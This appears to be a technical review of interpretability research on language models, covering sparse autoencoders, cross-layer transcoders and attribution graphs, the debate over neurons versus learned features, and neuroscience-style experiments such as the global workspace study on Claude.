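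The first neuron reads 1 when feature 1 is active and −0.5 when either of the others is, so it looks polysemantic. But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, distinguishes the two. Superposition means that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The superposition hypothesis adds that this is why neurons have several meanings. In the two-input network from the earlier sections, the sum $s$ and the difference $d$ both respond to both inputs, but there is no superposition because two numbers are enough to represent two inputs.

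### Learning a list of features

If superposition is the problem, researchers need to recover the directions without knowing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few items from a large list of features. It computes

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $b$ and $c$ are learned constants, and $a$ is a list much longer than $h$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and each entry of $a$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training minimises

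$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i,$$

which is the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty of strength $\lambda$.

Reconstruction alone cannot distinguish the lists (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5), which produce the same hidden state because the three directions above add up to zero. The penalty is $\lambda$ for the first list and $2.5\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the first, which has a single active feature. The penalty also makes readings slightly too low. For a hidden state equal to $f_1$, the total loss is $(1-a_1)^2 + \lambda a_1$, which is smallest at $a_1 = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the SAE reads 0.95 instead of 1.

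The result is a list of unlabelled features. Researchers usually label a feature by examining the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it makes more likely. These labels can mislead. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner found two features that both looked as if they meant "green" and were both active when they asked Claude for the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature connects to later features for colour codes, and suppressing it when they asked for the hex value of green made Claude give the code for blue instead.

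The same researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 groups of three to five similar features and asked it to pick the one that would change an answer. With the usual descriptions, it scored 0.446 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Adding each feature's downstream connections improved the score to 0.355, which is still poor. The researchers used cross-layer transcoder features, which the next part explains, but the labels come from the same kind of evidence as SAE labels.

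SAEs also lose information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model's residual stream at a single layer made the model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Training from different random starts also produces different features, and SAEs perform worse than simple baselines on some tasks, as later sections discuss.

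An SAE produces far too much for people who audit models to read. It lists active features separately for every token, and many of them concern syntax or particular words. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson averaged the residual stream over each turn of a conversation (one message from the user or the assistant) and trained an SAE on the averages. A 500-token reply then gives one list of features instead of 500.

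In one example, the assistant wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. Given a turn's features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked that turn out of ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with ordinary ones, which often reveal specific phrases. But Sonnet preferred the turn-averaged features as a full description of the turn 77% of the time. The second result probably matters more to an auditor who wants to know what went wrong in a conversation, although both results come from a language model's judgement of one 7-billion-parameter model.

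### From features to a graph

An SAE describes a hidden state at one point but not how the network computed it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains that SAE features are hard to connect because each one typically combines many neurons, and each neuron applies its own nonlinear function. One feature's effect on a later one therefore can't be reduced to a single number that holds for every input. The paper's transcoder learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input, using a wider layer in which few features are active at once. Researchers can then follow features through the transcoder and ignore the neurons.

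Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, extended this to a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,h^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $h^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output, and JumpReLU sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training again minimises a reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, but this penalty levels off for strongly active features, so it barely shrinks them. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.

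To explain one output, the researchers build an attribution graph. They run the model on a prompt and hold its attention shares and rescaling factors fixed at the values they took. Every feature then affects the input of later features in a straight line, and the connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes from what $s$ writes to what $t$ reads. If $s$ has an activation of 4 and the weight is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the input of $t$. Adding all such contributions gives the total input. Where the transcoder fails to reproduce an MLP's output, the graph includes an error node for the difference, which affects later features but has no explanation of its own. The full graph can have millions of connections, so an algorithm removes the least influential. By default this leaves about a tenth of the nodes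 and explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

### How Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model might have identified the state first or memorised a link between the two cities.

The graph contains both a route through Texas and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses it. On the first route, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Separately, features for "capital" activate a group that makes the model name some capital city. Both groups feed features that promote the word "Austin".

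This account describes the transcoder, so the researchers tested whether it also holds for Haiku by changing features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the name-a-capital group, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the name-a-capital group but hardly affected the Texas features. When the researchers suppressed the name-a-capital group, Haiku gave an answer that wasn't a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the Texas step matters, because if Haiku had only memorised pairs of cities, there would be no reason to expect Sacramento. Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes took a stronger intervention, which suggests that the replacement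 features fit less naturally into the circuit.

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the size of the answer, at about 92. Another set uses only the last digits and includes features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which promote answers ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98, as though it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, when the same reasoning predicts 92, so the account is incomplete even for a simple sum.

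### What the replacement model leaves out

A transcoder that fully replaces a model's MLPs does much worse than the graphs might suggest. In an 18-layer test model, the version with transcoder features chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. This was a hard test, because the researchers had excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. For Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. In an example graph from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt through features, and the other 39% came from error nodes.

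Attribution graphs sometimes leave out an important part of the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitalization, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so they couldn't trace why it refused. A larger gap is that the graphs don't explain why the model attends to particular words. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Wang and colleagues' circuit was largely about how heads select what to attend to, which an attribution graph with fixed attention would have missed.

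The graph may also show the wrong steps. In the toy network, a cross-layer transcoder could skip the sum and write $2x_1 + 2x_2$ straight to the output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that in small logical networks with a known mechanism, the transcoder replaces a chain of steps with several single steps, and that the sparsity penalty can encourage this. Ameisen and colleagues saw a similar effect with the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Transcoders trained separately for each layer showed a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1. The collapsed graph is simpler, but it hides part of the mechanism if the original model really alternates between Copenhagen and Denmark features, as the layer-by-layer version suggested.

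When the researchers made the same changes in the model and in its replacement, the effects agreed fairly well one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew with each layer after that. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases are the successes. According to Neuronpedia, a website for sharing interpretability results, several groups have since re-implemented attribution graphs for open models, so outsiders can check how typical those cases are.

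### The case for using the network's own neurons

All these errors come from replacing the network with something easier to interpret. A growing number of researchers think the replacement was unnecessary because the network's original neurons are already good parts to analyze.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons were wrong to use the output of an MLP block, where the last matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Olah's rotation argument shows that coordinates in the residual stream have no special status, but neurons do because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. On a test of whether Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to their subjects ("The parents are"), using neurons instead of MLP outputs made circuits about 100 times smaller.

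SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than neuron circuits until the researchers changed how they estimated each neuron's importance. Like the attribution patching described earlier, their method, RelP, multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by a derivative, but it treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by the factor that step applied on that input. With RelP, neurons did at least as well as SAE features. About 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the behaviour, and removing them eliminated it.

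Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment in Llama. They found 257 influential neurons and labelled them with descriptions that Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce had generated in 2024. For each neuron, a language model had written 20 candidate descriptions, and a second model had predicted the neuron's activations from each one. Choi's team kept the description that gave the best predictions. Arora and colleagues picked 23 of the 257 neurons that had especially meaningful descriptions, and these neurons fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku. Suppressing the Texas group made Llama name the capitals of other states. Changing just one neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

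Finding the same steps in a different model with different parts is impressive, though less surprising than it looks, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and already knew which groups to expect. They also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found that transcoder features scored better than neurons on all their measures, including how interpretable a language model judged them to be. Arora and colleagues object that Ameisen and colleagues switched off weakly active neurons for this comparison and never tried simply tracing a circuit with all the neurons.

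### Cammarata's argument

The broadest version of this view comes from Nick Cammarata, who helped find the original evidence for superposition. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread that evidence. The key example was a circuit in InceptionV1 where a car feature seemed to be stored across unrelated dog neurons for later use. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

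Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network with modern architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the last layer's neurons to be easily interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly legible. Smaller versions had more general neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. These results are in tension with superposition, which predicts that a network with too few neurons will combine unrelated features. But the new architecture could have removed superposition that existed in the original network, so Cammarata also retrained the original design and followed its least legible neurons as they developed.

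Neurons seemed to grow by what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new uses close to its existing ones, and those lead to further uses. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its uses were unrelated. On this account, the neuron's history explains why it has those uses, and researchers don't need to separate them before studying the network.

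Language models gave similar results. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, and the two sides can have different meanings. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata warns that the new figures depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one considers a single job. This is a big qualification, because a neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" has one job or two depending on whether one accepts recursive generalization.

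Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, made more measurable claims in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Language model agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage. The judge was 95% accurate against random text, a fairly easy test because random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

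The sparsity result looks weaker across more models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed 23 open models the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted the neurons they needed per token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had also left intact an expert that processes every token in the model they tested. Including that expert raises the share of active neurons their rule kept from 7.8% to about 18%. An investigator would still have an enormous circuit to study for each token, even if every neuron were labelled perfectly.

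Another result suggests that researchers should have been looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream, as well as what activates it. Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, in Anthropic's fellows programme, examined both. One neuron in Llama seems to mix unrelated concepts because it is active for questions about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the name "John" in both cases. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

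### What the critics dispute

Cammarata's essay drew strong objections even before these follow-up papers appeared. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, and estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Neel Nanda said the work was interesting but didn't significantly change the big picture.

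The later experiments partly answer Potts, since they produce predictions that others can test, and inneratom-ai has already tested one. They do much less to answer Hilton, because labeling every neuron only identifies the parts, and explaining a mechanism also requires knowing how the parts interact. Cammarata concedes that researchers don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

A network could still have superposition even if each of its neurons had exactly one meaning. A deep model has far more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons' contributions to the stream would have to overlap. Anyone reading the stream directly, with a probe for example, would still face interference between features.

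### Decomposing the weights, or training sparse ones

Researchers can also look for parts in the weights themselves. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* (2025), by Bushnaq and colleagues, belongs to this line of work, which Goodfire includes in its research. The idea is to write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, chosen so that any one input needs only a few of them. For the toy network, the matrix that computes $s$ and $d$ splits into

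$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first piece computes the sum and the second the difference. Removing the second never changes the output, so the first is the only part of this matrix that the mechanism needs. In a real network, an optimiser has to find the pieces. It searches for pieces that add up to the original weights, such that each input needs as few of them as possible and removing the others leaves the output unchanged. Because the pieces add up to the network's own weights, they have less room than a transcoder to compute the answer in a different way from the network. Weight decomposition also applies to attention, which transcoders don't cover. Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* reports that Dan Balsam,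 Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to end up with several tools: weight decomposition for attention, little or no decomposition for MLPs, which are already fairly sparse, and something else for the residual stream.

The remaining option is to train a network that is easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models similar to GPT-2 but forced the vast majority of weights to be zero. Each neuron has only a few dozen connections, while an ordinary one can have thousands. For each of several simple tasks, they removed as many components as they could, replacing each with its average activation, and treated what remained as the circuit. Having fewer connections makes a circuit easier to draw, but the explanation applies to the new model and not to the ones people use. They have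 preliminary results on using sparse models to explain an existing dense one. Their main aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps with the abilities of GPT-3.

### What would decide between features and neurons

Both sides can point to parts with sensible labels, so finding more of these parts won't resolve the disagreement. The two accounts differ over whether networks store concepts in combinations of neurons that are individually unrelated to those concepts. In the two-neuron example, a later component recovered feature 2 by combining both neurons and dropping negative scores. Cammarata looked for such a component in the car circuit and did not find one.

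Clear evidence for learned features would be a combination of neurons that represents a concept their individual descriptions don't suggest, and that later neurons respond to. Changing the combination would also have to change the model's behaviour as the concept predicts, including on prompts not used to find it. If researchers found many such combinations in ordinary language models, neurons could not be the right parts to break the network into, even if most of them looked easy to interpret. If thorough searches kept failing, there would be little reason to train a dictionary of features for MLPs.

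Failed searches are never conclusive, so it would help to test features and neurons on the same model, with the same number of each and equally long descriptions. A judge would see only the descriptions and connections, and predict what happens when researchers change a feature or neuron on a new prompt. The researchers would then make that change in the original model to check the prediction. So far, Arora and colleagues have compared the size and faithfulness of circuits, and Ameisen and colleagues have compared features and neurons using their own graph measures and a language model's ratings. Neither comparison tests whether the labels predict the effects of interventions, which differed between the two "green" features.

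## The case for methods from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute over neurons and features. They first proposed that single cells represented whole objects, such as faces, then turned to patterns of activity across many cells, and later to how those patterns change over time. Hu and colleagues trace this history and note that researchers studying image classifiers went through a very similar one. Supporters of borrowing from neuroscience want to avoid repeating it. Brain researchers have spent decades inferring mechanisms from partial evidence, so both their experimental designs and their mistakes should be useful to people studying neural networks.

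These methods haven't yet explained the brain, and they revealed little when neuroscientists tried them on a microprocessor whose design was already known, as a later section describes. They may still reveal more about a neural network, because it allows much better versions of the same experiments, as earlier sections explained.

### Three levels of explanation

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) recommends a framework from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated three levels of explaining a system. The paper's example is a cash register. At the computational level, it adds. At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal digits from right to left and carry, or work in binary. At the implementation level, it has gears or silicon circuits.

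The two-input network from the earlier sections outputs twice the sum of its inputs (computational level). It adds the inputs and then doubles the result (algorithmic level), using weights of 1, 1 and 2 (implementation level). A network that doubles each input and then adds the results matches it only at the computational level.

He and colleagues think interpretability researchers have concentrated on implementation and neglected the computational level. Someone who wants to find the circuit for deception, for instance, first needs a definition of lying that applies to a language model, and a good record of when the model does it. Careful behavioural tests can also tell researchers what to look for inside. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and found that image classifiers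 relied more on texture. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki would instead start by documenting what the neurons do and then ask what that could be good for. He argues that beginning with everyday terms like "memory" builds folk psychology into the results.

### The borrowed methods

In a lesion study, researchers find out which abilities a person or animal loses after damage to part of the brain. An ablation is the same experiment on a neural network. Suppose removing component A cuts a model's arithmetic score from 90% to 40% but leaves its grammar score at 95%. A may do arithmetic, or arithmetic may be more fragile than grammar, so that almost any damage would harm it first. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation. Here, that would require a second component, B, whose removal harms grammar and spares arithmetic, since fragility can't explain both results.

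Neuroscientists also stimulate the brain with small electric currents, which has shown that face-selective areas affect the perception of faces. The equivalent for a network is steering. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and asked what it detected. They then added the Jacobian lens vector for a word such as "lightning" (the direction that makes Claude more likely to say that word) to the activations on the user's message. Claude named the planted word in most trials, and "lightning" did not appear in its reply before the point where Claude named it. This is more informative than if Claude had tended to say "lightning" throughout its reply, which would show only that the vector makes the word more likely.

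Neuroscientists call probing "population decoding." Inspecting neurons one by one can miss information that a population carries. In 2013, Rigotti and colleagues found that they could still decode a task's variables from activity in the prefrontal cortex after excluding every neuron that responded selectively to those variables. Neuroscientists also train a decoder on activity from one moment and test it on other moments to see whether the code stays the same. Researchers can do the same with a transformer by training a probe on one layer and testing it on others.

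An encoding model works in the opposite direction, predicting the activity from features the researcher thinks it represents. In the toy network, a decoder recovers the sum $s$ perfectly. But if the two inputs are independent and have equal variance, an encoding model that uses only the sum explains exactly half the variance of the hidden state $(s, d)$, so the researcher can see that the hidden state also represents something else. He and colleagues note that encoding models are rare in interpretability and recommend them for finding such gaps. The reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders serve a related purpose, though the autoencoders learn their features in training instead of taking them from a hypothesis.

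Representational similarity analysis lets researchers compare two systems whose units don't correspond, such as a brain area and a network layer. They present the same set of items to both, build a table for each system of how similar its responses to every pair of items are, and compare the tables. One common score is centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}},$$

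where $K$ and $L$ are the two tables after centring, which removes the average of each row and column. A score of 1 means that the tables match up to an overall scale.

Gurnee and colleagues used CKA to compare the geometry of Claude's lens vectors at different layers. The layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third of the network, a long middle stretch and a few layers at the end. Neel Nanda's team found less distinct blocks in Qwen 3.6 27B, where the middle looked more like two or three overlapping bands.

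However, a high CKA score is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The toy network, whose hidden state is $(s, d)$, and the network that keeps $(x_1, x_2)$ have a CKA of 1, even though only the first computes a sum at that stage. This is because, for any two inputs, the dot product of the first network's hidden states is twice that of the second's. The score also depends on $d$, which the first network never uses.

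The last borrowed method is the functional localizer. People's brains differ in layout, so a neuroscientist interested in language first scans each person reading sentences and reading lists of nonsense words, then selects the brain regions that respond more to the sentences. Further experiments use only those regions. A researcher can select units in a language model by the same contrast, ablate them, and compare the damage with that from ablating the same number of random units. Selecting units by a fixed rule stops the researcher from picking ones that happen to fit the theory.

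Gurnee and colleagues did something close to this when they looked for attention heads that carry lens vectors from one text position to another. They used the heads' weights, rather than their responses, to select the top 1% in the middle layers for how strongly and faithfully they transmit these vectors. Switching off these heads reduced the rate at which Claude reported planted words from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads from the same layers did not lower it. The damage was fairly specific, since on ordinary text, removing the selected heads changed Claude's most likely next token at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

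### What songbirds and mice teach about interventions

When Otchy and colleagues (2015) temporarily silenced a brain region involved in song in zebra finches, the birds' singing broke down immediately. When they permanently destroyed the region, the birds sang badly for a while and then recovered. If the region produced the song, destroying it should have been at least as harmful as silencing it. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits further along, so its effect can't be attributed to the silenced region alone.

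A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a neuron needs a total input of 10 to fire. It gets 8 from the circuit that holds the song's pattern and a steady 5 from another region. Silencing that region leaves only 8, so the neuron stops firing and the song stops. If the neuron's threshold later drifts down to 6, it fires again in the right pattern. The silenced region had supplied input the neuron needed to fire, but not the song's pattern.

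An ablated network resembles the silenced bird, because its weights don't adjust during the experiment. In this example, zero ablation would remove the steady 5 and make the region look essential, while mean ablation would keep it and correctly show that the region doesn't carry the pattern. A researcher could also imitate the permanent lesion by removing a component, training the network briefly and seeing whether the behaviour returns. But training might build a new mechanism, so recovery would show only that the network can produce the behaviour without the component after this training.

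The mouse experiment is more encouraging. Li and colleagues (2016) trained mice to wait briefly before making a movement. During the wait, the activity of neurons in the motor cortex on both sides of the brain predicted the movement. This could mean that one side kept the plan by itself, that each side kept a separate copy, or that each side depended on the other.

The researchers silenced one side for part of the delay. This disrupted its activity, but the right pattern quickly returned once the silencing ended. When they silenced both sides, the pattern had not returned by the end of the delay. So one side can hold the plan while the other is silent, then restore the other through the connection between them. A researcher who ran only the first experiment and checked only the movement might have wrongly concluded that the area didn't matter. Running only the second might have led them to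 conclude, also wrongly, that the area worked as a single unit.

This design suits language models because they have backups too. When researchers ablated the Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small, for example, other heads took over the copying. Based on Li and colleagues' experiment, researchers could ablate the suspected backups separately and together, then record the internal activity as well as the model's answer.

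### The workspace experiments on Claude

Gurnee and colleagues' study of July 2026 is the most complete transfer of ideas from neuroscience so far. It takes its hypotheses from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that mostly work separately, and information becomes available to all of them when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity. This is a theory of consciousness, but the researchers tested only its claims about how information is used and took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

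The researchers looked for a workspace with five properties. Its information should be available for report, open to deliberate control, used in step-by-step reasoning, and usable by many different operations. The workspace should also be selective, meaning that routine processing goes on without it. Their candidate was the J-space, the small part of an activation that can be built from a few lens vectors. They had chosen these vectors for their connection to words Claude might say, which partly built in the first property but did not guarantee the other four.

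As an earlier section described, swapping lens vectors changes which sport Claude names, while the much larger part of a concept that lies outside the J-space has little effect. Even that small effect passes through the J-space, since it fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant lens vectors at their normal strength.

To test control, they asked Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange". When they told Claude to ignore a topic, the topic showed up much less in the lens, but still more than when they never mentioned it. People have the same trouble when told not to think of a white bear.

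To test reasoning, the researchers used 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping the middle step for another, such as "spider" for "ant", changed the answer to match in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step stopped working earlier in the network than swapping the answer directly, by about 17% of the network's depth. This is evidence against the explanation that the vector for "ant" simply contained some of "6", the number of legs on an ant, because both swaps should then work at the same depth.

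The evidence that many operations use the contents of the J-space is more mixed. The same swap, replacing "France" with "China", changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the new answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong vectors for them.

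#### Changing Spanish to French

To test selectivity, the researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, Claude answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Its answers also changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour" and, for the currency before the euro, from the peseta to the franc.

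But when the researchers asked Claude to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish. It could also still detect a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. Results were similar across eight passages. The lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all these tasks, so a probe would have found the information in all of them, including those where Claude didn't need it in that form.

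The researchers made the swap only on the tokens of the question, so Claude could still have picked up the language from the passage itself when it continued the text. A second experiment avoids this problem by making its swap at every position. Claude tracks the number of characters in a line so that it can break lines at the right width. The researchers gave it text with lines of just over 40 characters and swapped every number in the forties for one in the sixties. When asked for the length of a line, Claude answered 65 instead of 46, and when asked for the first letter of that number, it answered S instead of F. But it kept breaking lines at the same place.

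But while Claude was only breaking lines, no numbers appeared in the lens, so the swap had almost nothing to change. The two experiments are much stronger evidence together. The Spanish experiment shows that a concept can be in the J-space without the task depending on it. The line-breaking experiment shows that Claude can use information that isn't in the J-space, and can bring it into the J-space when a question requires it.

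#### Removing the J-space

The researchers next ablated the ten most active lens vectors at every position across a range of layers. They spared any word among Claude's ten most likely next tokens so that it could still say the answer. They then tested it on 14 kinds of task. Even the heaviest ablation hardly affected multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment or grammar, finding the odd one out, or copying an answer from a text. But accuracy on the questions with an unstated middle step dropped to near zero. Sonnet 4.5 fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on these questions and on analogies, summaries, translation, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets.

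The two groups of tasks may differ in more than how much reasoning they require. Most of the tasks on which Claude's performance held up involve choosing among given options or copying given text, while those on which it fell require Claude to produce new words. Because the ablation removes directions that correspond to words, it may make producing new words harder regardless of the reasoning involved. A comparison on school mathematics problems is less affected by differences between tasks because it uses the same questions in both conditions. Claude's performance fell much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly, as one would expect if the J-space normally holds intermediate results.

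#### How much the workspace holds

The J-space is small. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance, and about 25 lens vectors are active at once. The researchers arrived at 25 by adding lens vectors one at a time to a reconstruction of the activation until the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would.

The lens showed only a few separate ideas at a time. As Claude read a list of unrelated words, about six appeared at any point across all the middle layers, and one or two at any single layer. With a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared once Claude had read the first few, including ones it hadn't reached yet, so it had evidently represented the category rather than memorised the list. When the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

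### The tests that neuroscientists asked for

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the neural version of workspace theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, reviewed drafts of the study and suggested experiments. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they see many parallels, including limited capacity, wide broadcasting, and the division between flexible and automatic processing. They call the swaps an experiment that "remains a dream for neuroscientists".

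The first draft did not address ignition, the sudden, strong and widespread activity that a faint stimulus can trigger in the brain. A faint stimulus either triggers ignition or fades, and a stimulus exactly at the threshold does each on some trials. The proposed test is to show a model stimuli of graded strength. Activity in the early layers should rise smoothly with the strength of the stimulus, while the J-space should switch on abruptly.

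Gurnee and colleagues added a version of this test. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two:

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\, e_A.$$

At each layer they measured how far the resulting activation $h_\alpha$ lay along the line from pure B to pure A:

$$\frac{(h_\alpha - h_B)\cdot(h_A - h_B)}{\lVert h_A - h_B\rVert^2}.$$

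Across 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, this share rose gradually with $\alpha$ in the early layers. From about 38% of the way through the network, where the J-space starts to carry meaningful words, the share stayed near 0 or 1 and jumped between them. The change also appeared in the full activation, measured without the lens, so it isn't an artefact of the method. But this result does not show competition for a limited space, and a network that has to settle on one country might well make the same jump without a workspace.

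Dehaene and Naccache proposed testing directly whether tasks compete for the workspace, by giving the model two at once. People slow down or fail at this because both tasks need it. Claude could represent two concepts at the same position, but it had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while representing another concept. Dehaene and Naccache describe the interference as moderate and say it is unclear whether Claude's limits resemble those of people.

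Another test came close to a double dissociation. The researchers gave Claude a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. Ablating the lens vector for "France" in the early part of the middle layers barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it say "France" about five times as often when asked for a different country. Ablating the same vector in later layers made Claude less likely to say "France" under either instruction. The vector therefore seems to have different roles at different depths, which an ablation across all layers would have hidden.

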